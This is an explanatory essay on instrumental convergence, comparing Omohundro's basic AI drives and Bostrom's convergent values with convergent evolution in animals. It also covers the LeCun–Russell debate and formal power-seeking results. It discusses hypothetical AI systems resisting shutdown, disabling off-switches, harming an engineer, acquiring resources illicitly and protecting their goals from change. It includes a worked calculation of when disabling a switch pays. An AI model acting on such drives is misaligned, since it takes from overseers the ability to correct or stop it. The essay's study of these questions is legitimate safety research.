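# Convergent evolution as an analogy for Omohundro's basic AI drives and Bostrom's instrumental convergence

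## What did Omohundro and Bostrom claim, and what did they say about evolution?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same intermediate ends. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make money would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving software, argued along these lines in talks and papers from 2007 onwards. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called the shared tendencies "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

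Omohundro and Bostrom both worked out the shared subgoals by asking what an agent with a goal would need to reach it. Neither based the claim on convergent evolution, in which distantly related species often end up alike, though the word "convergence" invites the comparison. Omohundro used animals partly as a comparison and partly as a contrast. Bostrom discussed evolution mainly to show how little an artificial mind need resemble an evolved creature.

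### Terms

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Sharks and dolphins are the standard example. Both have a smooth, tapering body with a fin on the back and a broad, flat tail. They share a very remote fish ancestor, but the dolphin's more recent ancestors were four-legged land mammals, and its back fin and tail flukes appeared only after that lineage returned to the sea. Water resists a moving body in the same way whatever the body's ancestry, so natural selection (the process by which heritable traits that improve reproductive success become more common in a population) produced much the same shape in both.

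Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. For example, the bones in a dolphin's flipper correspond to the bones in a human arm because dolphins and people inherited the limb from the same early mammals. Whether a similarity was inherited matters for drawing general lessons. A habit that a hundred species inherited from one ancestor arose only once and might have been an accident, but if it arose separately in a hundred lineages, something about the problem those animals faced probably explains it.

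A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one that it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on artificial superintelligence, compares agents to drivers who are heading to all sorts of places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

### Omohundro's argument

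The argument is easiest to follow in Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from a San Francisco conference in September 2007. It starts with the economists' model of a rational agent. The agent has a utility function *U*, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a subjective probability distribution *P*, which holds its beliefs about what will follow from what. It scores each available action *a* by expected utility:

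EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*), added up over all possible outcomes *o*

It then takes the action with the highest score.

John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and their successors derived the rule from axioms about rational choice, but Omohundro conceded that an AI with a complicated history need not obey any particular set of axioms. He therefore used wasted resources to explain why a machine built from neural networks or theorem-provers should come to behave like this. He called anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards a "vulnerability". For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive around the bay for ever, spending time and fuel to get back to the starting point.

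An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose resources similarly. Suppose it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60%. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. The bookmaker collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar whatever the weather. Omohundro called such arrangements "Dutch bets". He relied on a theorem that an agent with none of these kinds of vulnerability must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, for some *U* and some *P*.

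A system that can inspect and rewrite its own code has a reason, whatever it already values, to remove each vulnerability it finds. Very different starting designs would therefore, in Omohundro's phrase, "converge onto this small class of rational economic systems". This part of his reasoning most resembles convergent evolution, but the designs converge because each system calculates what would serve its goals, with no population or reproduction involved.

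Omohundro derived the drives from a further premise, about physics. Anything a system does, including computing and building, takes matter, space, time and free energy (energy available to do work). He reasoned that having more of these cannot lower the utility a system can reach, because it can leave the surplus unused. For almost any goal, having more will help. In the 2007 talk he drew four drives from this: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition, and creativity, by which he meant finding new ways to turn resources into utility. *The Basic AI Drives* has a longer list, which includes drives towards self-modelling, self-improvement and protecting the utility function. Omohundro defined a drive there as a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

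That definition does not specify how often attempts to counteract the drives would succeed. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of the forecast, separates a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim in Omohundro's paper.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's running example was a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. If the robot expects to win a thousand more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, then putting the plug out of an engineer's reach scores higher than leaving it within reach. The robot therefore moves to protect the plug, though nobody instructed it to survive. Omohundro (2013) extended the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot believes the engineer will keep trying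 to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the engineer, since nothing in a chess utility function gives murder a negative weight.

The same calculation gives the robot a reason to protect its goal. Suppose the engineer wants it to play checkers as well. It would then play less chess, which is a loss by its present utility function, so it will resist the change. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored contents in some odd way. It might take up so much storage that deleting the parts least likely to matter is worthwhile. Or an agent might add a preference for costly revenge and show it to its rivals to deter them.

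Chess books and tutors cost money and search algorithms need processors, so the robot has a reason to rob banks and break into other computers. It also has a reason to improve its own algorithms, because it does the work of an improvement once and benefits for as long as it runs. One failure depends on how the programmers phrase the goal. If the utility function rewards a high number in an internal register of games won, the easiest way to satisfy it is to increment the register and never play. Omohundro thought this problem would not arise if the function rewarded actual victories in the world.

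None of these steps mentions an animal. They need only a goal, some foresight and a world in which action uses up resources.

### Where animals come into it

Omohundro used biological language, starting with the word "drive". He told the 2007 audience that he chose it because the tendencies "are analogous to human drives". He meant the analogy narrowly. An agent need not follow a drive that conflicts with its explicit goal, but resisting the drive has an economic cost. Hunger is a fair parallel, since a person can fast for a reason but suffers for it. In 2013 Omohundro extended the comparison to animal drives in general, again on the ground that such tendencies operate unless something contradicts them.

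Omohundro used his longest biological example as a contrast. When he was younger, his family had a car with a shiny bumper, and a male bird mistook its own reflection there for a rival. The bird flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, gaining no territory or offspring. In Omohundro's terms, the bumper had exposed a vulnerability in the bird's preferences. He pointed out that if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers for many generations, males that ignored them would have outbred males that attacked them, and the flaw would have disappeared.

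Natural selection removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually occur. In his 2008 conference talk, Omohundro added a mechanism: a competing species can benefit from another's irrationality, much as a bookmaker profits from a bad bettor, and selection then acts against the harmful behaviour. He thought that markets and evolution both make agents more rational, but only where some competitor is already exploiting the weakness. A self-improving machine would look for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, and would repair any that took few enough resources to fix.

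Because of this contrast, animals provide only limited evidence for or against Omohundro's thesis. He never expected evolution to make animals fully rational, so a species that squanders food or fails to protect itself in some novel setting does not count against him. Prudent behavior in animals also only weakly supports his claim about machines, which rests on deliberate self-inspection, a process animals lack. He expected AI systems to fit the economists' model better than people do.

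By 2012 Omohundro was drawing the parallel more boldly. He wrote that the argument did not depend on the agent being a machine, and that the same drives appear in rational animals, in humans, and in corporations and political groups with simplistic goals. He said the biological precept "survive and replicate" expresses two of the drives. He also pointed to insects, which dodge predators expertly even though their responses are entirely pre-programmed.

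The insect presumably doesn't reason from goals, so it is an awkward case for an argument about such reasoning. Omohundro answered that when a system has little computing power, a "shaper" can choose its fixed responses in advance, as evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, and as researchers shape AI systems to behave in desired ways. In his formal version, the shaper is fully rational: it has a utility function and a probability distribution, and picks the best available design. Natural selection fits that description loosely at best, since it has no foresight and can produce behavior like that of the bird at the bumper.

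In these passages, Omohundro used animals and firms to illustrate a conclusion he had already reached from economics and physics. He did not compare lineages, ask whether two species had acquired a behaviour separately, or distinguish inherited similarities from independently evolved ones, all of which an argument from convergent evolution would require. In his 2008 talk, he also called self-improvement a sort of force of nature, but his evidence was the $8 billion that the human self-improvement industry was then worth, which concerns only one species.

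### Bostrom's thesis and his five values

Bostrom paired the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Even so, he described three ways to predict some of what a superintelligent machine would do. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a goal they know. It may be a digital copy of a human brain and have kept human motives. Or one can look for subgoals that would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue. This third way relies on instrumental convergence. In biological terms, the copied brain resembles its original by descent, which is close to homology, and Bostrom treated it separately from convergence.

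Bostrom named five convergent values. The first is self-preservation, because an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving. Humans tend to value survival for its own sake as well. An artificial agent that doesn't might still have an instrumental reason to survive.

Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present final goals from being changed. An agent has reason to do this because it will do more for those goals in the future if it still has them. Bostrom thought this was more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to preserve any one physical body, so long as something with the same goals carries on. Like Omohundro, he listed exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would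 make deals with it otherwise.

Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Bostrom hedged this claim heavily, and here he differed from Omohundro. A clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet one, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving the incoherence alone and saves the effort of removing it. Omohundro had granted that some repairs might take too many resources, but he still expected machines to end up close to full rationality. Bostrom saw "no general reason" to expect an agent to seek forms of enhancement that are of no use to it. His example of an agent that benefits from having less intelligence was an animal, the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after it settles on a rock.

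The fourth value, technological perfection, is the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent wants. Whether one technology is better than another depends on whose goals are considered. For example, mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers still had good reasons to oppose them.

The last value is resource acquisition. People gather far more than they need to live on, and Bostrom put much of this down to social motives such as status and the search for mates. But he thought that even a superintelligence with no rivals to impress could have reason to gather more than a modest amount. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count, then to check the check, and it would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The reason to acquire resources is weaker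 for agents that lack the technology to gather them easily, and for agents whose competitors have already taken them.

These reasons all have the same form: something would raise an agent's chance of success whatever its goal, so a capable enough agent would notice it. Bostrom used humans throughout to test and qualify these inferences, often as a cautionary example, because human behaviour mixes instrumental reasons with things that people want for their own sake.

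### Aliens and the word "drive"

Bostrom brought up evolution early in the 2012 paper, mostly to set it aside. He was arguing against reading human motives into other minds. His example, borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the old science fiction covers that show bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find them attractive. An AI's motives, he wrote, could be even less human-like than those of such an alien. An intelligent alien has presumably evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

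Bostrom expected creatures with wholly separate histories to share motives because natural selection had shaped them both. This is a prediction about convergent evolution, though he did not call it that. He did not extend this expectation to the final goals of machines. On his account, a machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand may well come to guard its energy supply and avoid damage, just as an alien does, but it would do so in order to keep counting.

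Bostrom objected to Omohundro's vocabulary on similar grounds. In a footnote he praised "AI drive" as short and evocative, but complained that it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. His counterexample was filing a tax return. People do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, which makes it a convergent instrumental goal, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The dispute is mostly about connotation, since Omohundro had defined his drives by their economic cost and not by how they feel, and Bostrom said the underlying idea was the same.

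The 2014 book keeps the contrast with evolved creatures. Its seventh chapter, "The superintelligent will", has the same five values. The extract that Bostrom adapted for the online magazine *Slate*, as quoted by Afflictor, repeats the alien example in nearly the same words but describes the alien as green and scaly.

### Convergent evolution, used for another question

Bostrom used the literature on convergent evolution in the same year, on a different problem. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examined a popular argument that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. A selection effect weakens this argument. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it arose among their own ancestors, so the fact that humans evolved is little evidence of how hard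 it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

Convergent evolution avoids part of this problem, because being an observer doesn't guarantee that intelligence also evolved in other lineages. On Earth it did, to some extent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the step from primitive nervous systems to fairly complex brains is probably not fantastically difficult. Their evidence concerns abilities, and they did not argue that octopuses and crows had converged on any set of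 goals.

Shulman and Bostrom also explained how a case of convergence can be weaker than it looks. Eyes have developed in many lineages, and those of humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different anatomy. Yet all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share regulatory genes such as PAX6, which were already present in the last common ancestor of every animal with eyes. Eyes are therefore convergent organs with some homologous machinery. Likewise, the common ancestor of octopuses and humans might have had some obscure feature that was essential to the later intelligence of both and needed extraordinary luck to appear. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so the animals that use them to flee, hoard or defend a territory are not fully independent cases either.

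## Does biology show convergence on these subgoals?

Writers compare instrumental convergence with convergent evolution for different purposes. Some use the comparison only to illustrate how unlike agents could end up behaving alike. Others use it as evidence, arguing that if unrelated lineages keep evolving a trait, some common pressure probably favours it, and the same pressure might act on AI systems. The comparison can also describe a mechanism, because developers select among AI systems by keeping some and discarding others. Facts about animals matter most when writers use the comparison as evidence.

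### Good tricks and attractors

In a 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher illustrated instrumental convergence by comparing it to convergent evolution. He borrowed the phrase "good trick" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett for an adaptation that helps in so many environments that lineages with very different histories repeatedly evolve it. Danaher's example was eyesight. He thought Bostrom's subgoals were much the same kind of thing, except that evolving lineages in effect pursue one end, passing on their genotypes, in many environments, while Bostrom's agents can differ in their ends as well.

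This difference weakens the comparison as evidence, though it does little harm to it as an illustration. If a thousand species independently evolve a habit, that shows the habit helps with reproduction in a thousand settings, but not that it would help an agent with a different goal, which is what Bostrom claimed.

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) argued for using biology as evidence in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*. They imagined alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals but know nothing about the physics of water. The aliens could learn a lot about how water resists a moving body from the shape that sharks and dolphins share. Kulveit and Hadshar thought that AI researchers are in a similar position, since nobody yet knows the "physics" of intelligence. They suggested that traits that keep reappearing in living things might reveal some of it.

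They described convergence using three terms. The attractor is the form that lineages evolve towards, such as the streamlined body. The selection pressure is whatever pushes them there, here the drag of water and the need to swim fast without wasting energy. The basin is the set of starting points from which the pressure leads to the attractor. Sharks and dolphins were both in the basin because they had backbones and hunted fish in a certain way. Squid and lobsters also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and never evolved that shape.

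Kulveit and Hadshar warned against mistaking homology for convergence. Their example was hooves, which they said are common because many animals inherited them from a shared ancestor. They also doubted some of the convergences that AI safety researchers take for granted, and listed self-preservation and power-seeking among the assumptions to check. The conditions that produce convergence might not extend to advanced AI, or the pressure toward these traits might be one of many and too weak to settle the outcome.

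### What trees depend on

Trees show how a trait can be convergent and still depend on an accident. If a tree is any tall, woody, long-lived plant with a trunk, then trees evolved many times, often from ancestors that were not trees. But all of those lineages are vascular plants, which have internal tissue for moving water and sugars, and vascular plants arose only once, around 420 to 430 million years ago.

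Fossils are needed to show that trees evolved repeatedly, because the plant family tree would show the same pattern if the first vascular plant had been a tree and many of its descendants had lost the trait. The fossils rule this out, since the earliest vascular plants were small and had neither leaves nor roots. Competition for light therefore produces trees repeatedly, but only once vascular tissue exists.

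A single origin is weak evidence that a trait was a fluke. The first vascular plants may have spread so fast that no rival design could establish itself, in which case vascular plants might evolve in every rerun of history. The answer also depends on the definition of a tree. A stricter definition that requires growth rings excludes tree ferns and coconut palms and limits trees to seed plants, a smaller and younger group than vascular plants.

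We can also ask what AI drives would depend on. Omohundro's chess robot protects its plug because it has a goal that lies partly in the future, a model of the world that includes itself as something an engineer can switch off, and some means of interfering. If any of these is missing, the reasoning no longer holds. Animals with nervous systems have at least rough versions of all three, and they have also been selected for reproduction. A survey of animals can't separate these four conditions, so it can't show which of them a machine would need.

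### Survival

Nearly every organism does something to stay alive, but this may reflect shared ancestry rather than convergence. *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* explains that biologists infer what the ancestor of all known life was like partly from the traits all living things share, because a universal trait probably descends from it. Self-preservation in a sense broad enough to cover both bacteria and deer may therefore have arisen only once. Some specific defences did evolve independently, such as the spines of hedgehogs and porcupines. Such cases are good evidence that predators exert a common pressure on their prey, but much weaker evidence about a machine that has no predators.

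Some animals also give up their lives. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal leaves the sting behind and dies. The detached sting keeps pumping venom and releases a chemical that alarms the rest of the colony. Some ants and termites burst their own body walls to release defensive chemicals. Workers of the ant *Forelius pusillus* seal the nest from the outside in the evening, and most of them are dead by morning.

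Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues (2014), in *Appetite for self-destruction*, found another case among stingless bees, which have only a vestigial sting and defend their nests by biting. They waved a small black felt flag at the nest entrances of 12 species in Brazil, three of which never attacked it. For the six most aggressive species, they tested whether a biting bee would let go to save itself. They brushed each bee for five seconds and, if it held on, pulled its wings with forceps until it either let go or was too damaged to fly. The proportion of bees that held on until they could no longer fly ranged from 7% to 83% across the six species, and was highest in *Trigona hyalinata*.

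Shackleton and colleagues called this a new example of convergent evolution, so separate lineages have evolved self-sacrifice independently. They explain it by inclusive fitness, which counts the offspring of relatives as well as an animal's own. A worker usually has no offspring, but the nest holds thousands of its kin. Older workers, which have little time left to live, tend to do the dangerous jobs.

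Other animals die in order to breed. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero-Gómez, 2026) reviews semelparous species, which reproduce once and then usually die. It counts about 5,000 reported cases among the million named animal species, or 0.5%, though the true number may be higher because most fish have been little studied. In some dasyurids, a family of marsupials, a surge of testosterone at maturity lets males search for mates and copulate for long periods without eating or sleeping. Their immune systems then collapse, their muscles break down and they bleed internally. Every male in the population is dead at about eleven and a half months. Males that mate less die at the same age, so exhaustion isn't the direct cause.

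Pacific salmon die in a physiologically similar way, and the two groups are so distantly related that they must have evolved it separately. According to *Reproductive Suicide*, surgically removing the organs that trigger the decline prevents this kind of death in some species, and the animals then live much longer.

These cases limit the analogy because natural selection favours survival only when it leads to more descendants. Traits that wear out or destroy the body can also spread if they leave more descendants. The argument that AI systems will preserve themselves because evolution preserves its creatures is therefore based on a mistaken description of evolution.

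However, we should expect an instrumental goal to give way where something else serves the end better. The bee's case also resembles Bostrom's point about software that can copy itself. A theory that explains both the fleeing deer and the suicidal bee risks explaining anything, but biologists can test this one. If survival matters only for later breeding, animals should give it up where they were unlikely to breed again anyway. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez report that comparisons across related species support this prediction for groups in which females breed once. The main risks to later breeding were long, dangerous breeding migrations and harsh seasons with little food. Chinook salmon normally die after spawning, but some hatchery-raised males that did not migrate recovered and spawned a second or third time.

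Where only the males die, the cause appears to be competition over mates. In both cases, selection over many generations produced the pattern, without any animal weighing its options. The pattern therefore supports the idea that the value of survival depends on what it brings, but it doesn't show that an individual agent would work this out and act on it.

### Resources

All organisms take in matter and energy, and this too goes back to the common ancestor. The cases where they stop are more informative. Mayflies feed underwater as nymphs for months or years, but the adults have no mouthparts or working gut. They live for a few days, during which the females may lay several clutches of eggs. The male dasyurids stop eating when the mating season begins. River lampreys move fat, protein and calcium from their bodies into their eggs and sperm. Some parents starve while they guard their young.

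Each of these animals has reached a point where more food would do less for its reproduction than using the reserves it already has. Omohundro points out that an agent can leave a surplus unused. This holds for resources that take no time or effort to gather, but a marsupial that stops to eat loses time in which a rival can mate. Animals also can't do much with a surplus. Bostrom makes an exception for agents that lack the technology to gather resources easily, which covers such cases.

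Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be in a different position, because once it can build one self-reproducing space probe, it can acquire each further star system with almost no extra effort. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant matter to build defences or to run more calculations about how to manage the planet. Animals show that acquiring resources is common and has limits. But neither the mayfly nor a squirrel burying nuts tests Bostrom's prediction, which concerns a machine free of the usual limits.

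Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even if something would help agents achieve their goals, this doesn't show that they will pursue it, let alone pursue it without limit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Animals also limit their pursuit of useful resources, but for a different reason, since they must balance competing demands that all serve reproduction.

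### Cognition

Intelligence is the strongest candidate for convergence. Kulveit and Hadshar list primates, crows and their relatives, whales and dolphins, and elephants as groups that evolved higher intelligence, and say there may be many more, depending on the threshold used. Tool use, the nearest thing animals have to Bostrom's technological perfection, also arose separately in crows and octopuses.

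Biologists still disagree about what causes high intelligence to evolve. Kulveit and Hadshar favour the hypothesis that social life drives it. A larger brain uses a lot of energy, and in an environment of fixed complexity, the benefit of understanding that environment better soon runs out. If the most important part of the environment is other clever animals, each gain in one individual makes it worthwhile for the others to catch up. All the groups on their list are social. If the hypothesis is right, only a fairly narrow range of starting conditions leads to high intelligence, and most animals are outside it.

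Some animals lose capabilities instead of gaining them. The sea squirt, which Bostrom discusses, digests its brain. Its larva needs to process information to choose a site, but has much less to decide once it has attached itself there permanently. Over generations, several populations of cave fish have separately lost their eyes in the dark, although Danaher used eyesight as an example of a trick that works nearly everywhere.

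These losses fit Bostrom's version of the thesis better than a stronger one. He noted that in standard formal models, information never has negative value, since an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. But those models leave out the resources needed to gather and store information. Bostrom expected an agent to prefer less knowledge and intelligence when having more would take more resources than it was worth, and the sea squirt meets that condition. He predicted a very strong interest in self-improvement only for an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, and no animal has been in that situation.

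Agency, meaning behaviour that an observer can usefully explain by attributing goals, looks less convergent than intelligence. Kulveit and Hadshar find it in many animals, but usually in a weak form. Predicting an animal's behaviour requires knowing its instincts and habits as well as its goals. They guess that pursuing a goal consistently takes more information processing than it is usually worth. This matters for the analogy because Omohundro and Bostrom described agents that pursue their goals consistently, and natural selection seems to have produced few of them.

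### Keeping the same goals

Goal-content integrity has no clear counterpart in biology. Cells repair their DNA, which preserves what a lineage passes on, but a genome is not a goal, and a lineage that copied itself perfectly would have no new variation for selection to work on. Animals' motives change a great deal over a lifetime, and the animals do nothing to prevent it. A young marsupial that spends its days looking for food does not resist the hormones that will make it stop eating. Bostrom's argument applies only to final goals, and he expected agents to revise their subgoals routinely, so the marsupial would not be a counterexample if its final goal was always reproduction. But that constant goal would belong to the process of selection, and the animal itself is not protecting anything.

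Humans sometimes protect their goals. Danaher mentions smokers who want to quit and set up incentives to hold their future selves to it. Yet Bostrom observed that people often seem content to let their values drift, and that some change them knowingly. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. He suggested explanations consistent with his thesis, such as a deeper wish to become a person who cares about someone in that way. Even if he was right, human behaviour gives goal-content integrity little positive support.

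The case for goal preservation therefore rests on the non-biological argument that an agent will do more for its present goals if it still has them later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the claim that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It distinguishes means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies on means-rationality alone, because it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any final goal.

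An example from the LessWrong forum's discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* illustrates the objection. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, so she had not failed at anything then, and by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

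One critic replied with a different example, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. This will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she is making sure she won't get one. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that depriving oneself of the means to a goal is normally irrational, but makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time the failure occurs. The critic answered that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take a necessary step towards what it wants now, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure occurs.

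Other commenters put the dispute in terms of utility functions. Suppose two actions would each make ten paperclips today, but one of them would also change the agent's goal from making paperclips to making cakes. An agent that scores only the next step is indifferent between them. An agent that looks further ahead has to use some standard to score the later states of the world, *s*ₜ. If it uses its present values, *V*₀, it maximises

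E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)], added up over all future times *t*

and it will reject the change, because a cake-maker produces few paperclips. If it scores each state by whatever values it will hold at that time, *V*ₜ, it maximises E[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)] instead. It would then do best to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

Southan replied that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, and that it does not assume any particular utility function or predict what agents will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps achieve it.

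Given that point, the objection does little to weaken Omohundro's argument, because his agents, like the chess robot that resists learning checkers, score outcomes by their present utility function. The objection is stronger against Bostrom's broader claim, which is meant to cover intelligent agents in general, including any with goals in a looser sense. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached an intermediate position through a different argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he considered agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards preserving those desires, but no guarantee that an agent would preserve them.

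## Would an AI that did not evolve acquire these subgoals?

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the Facebook AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that fears of an AI takeover rest on a confusion about evolution. They wrote that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured animals that had them. Intelligence emerged under the same pressure, so the two occur together in animals. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, they concluded that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

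They also denied that intelligence produces a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals and live mostly alone. These cases are good evidence that clever animals need not want to dominate others, but they have less bearing on whether such animals would try to survive, since an orangutan that doesn't want to dominate other orangutans still avoids tigers.

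The main argument also has a gap, because even if natural selection explains every survival instinct in animals, a machine could have some other reason to keep operating.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered such a reason when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell said the robot will press the button, however small the risk of shutdown, even though it has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee".

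A milder version, in which the robot can disable only its own off-switch, shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the robot scores a delivered coffee as 1 and shutdown as 0, and that there is a 10% chance of someone switching it off before it arrives. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee and scores 1, minus whatever the disabling costs. It will therefore disable the switch whenever that costs less than a tenth of the coffee's value. In general,

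gain from disabling the switch = *p* × (*V* − *S*) − *c*

where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* the value of success, *S* the score for shutdown and *c* the cost of disabling the switch.

If the designers set *S* equal to *V*, so that shutdown scores as highly as success, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch. But it then has no reason to prefer delivering coffee to being shut down, and if the trip to the kitchen takes any effort, it would do better to switch itself off.

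An AI can make this calculation without having evolved. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it needs only a lasting goal, a model of the switch and a way to interfere with it. If its goal covered only the next second, it would ignore a switch that someone might press in a minute.

### LeCun's answer

LeCun replied that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has brought the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. That is true of this robot, but Russell's example concerns the time before the robot delivers the coffee.

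LeCun mainly argued that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty for touching the switch. A penalty of 0.2 is enough when the chance of shutdown is 10%, because the robot would lose 0.2 to gain 0.1, but it is too small when the chance is 50%.

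The designers must also anticipate other ways a robot could avoid shutdown. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he argued that a robot powerful enough to kill people could protect itself just as well by putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off-switch. Russell answered that a robot no one could ever switch off was one of the things designers were trying to avoid.

Zador's other, stronger objection was that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If interfering with the switch gave people a 15% chance of catching and stopping the robot, its chance of success would fall to 0.85, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. Russell replied that he had claimed only that disabling the human was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. He was right, but the example then shows only that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist, not how often resistance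 would be worthwhile for real machines.

LeCun also wanted people to be able to change an AI's objectives when problems appeared, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this supported his side, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. A robot that judges the future by its present objective may also treat a change of objective much as it treats shutdown, although the timing problem raises doubts about whether rationality requires this.

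Russell's own proposal was to stop building machines with fixed, known objectives. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) offers two related conjectures without proving them. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

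By then the argument had moved away from evolution. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing badly specified objectives, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

### Does the result hold for most goals?

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, not only the coffee robot's. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues developed a formal way to test this broader claim. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. They held the environment fixed and asked which actions would be best under most reward functions.

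Suppose an agent must choose one of three states to stay in permanently: the kitchen, the garden or shutdown. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by avoiding it in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown and a different reward for every state, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

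Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of everything another action leads to. Under certain conditions on how the agent can reach those options, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. They illustrated shutdown with the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player and end the game. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's scoring.

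"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives convergent evolution as an earlier example of convergence, citing the separate origins of flight. It also cites computer vision networks, which reliably learn to detect edges. The paper's own result requires only an environment in which staying active leaves more options open, so it does not depend on ancestry or selection.

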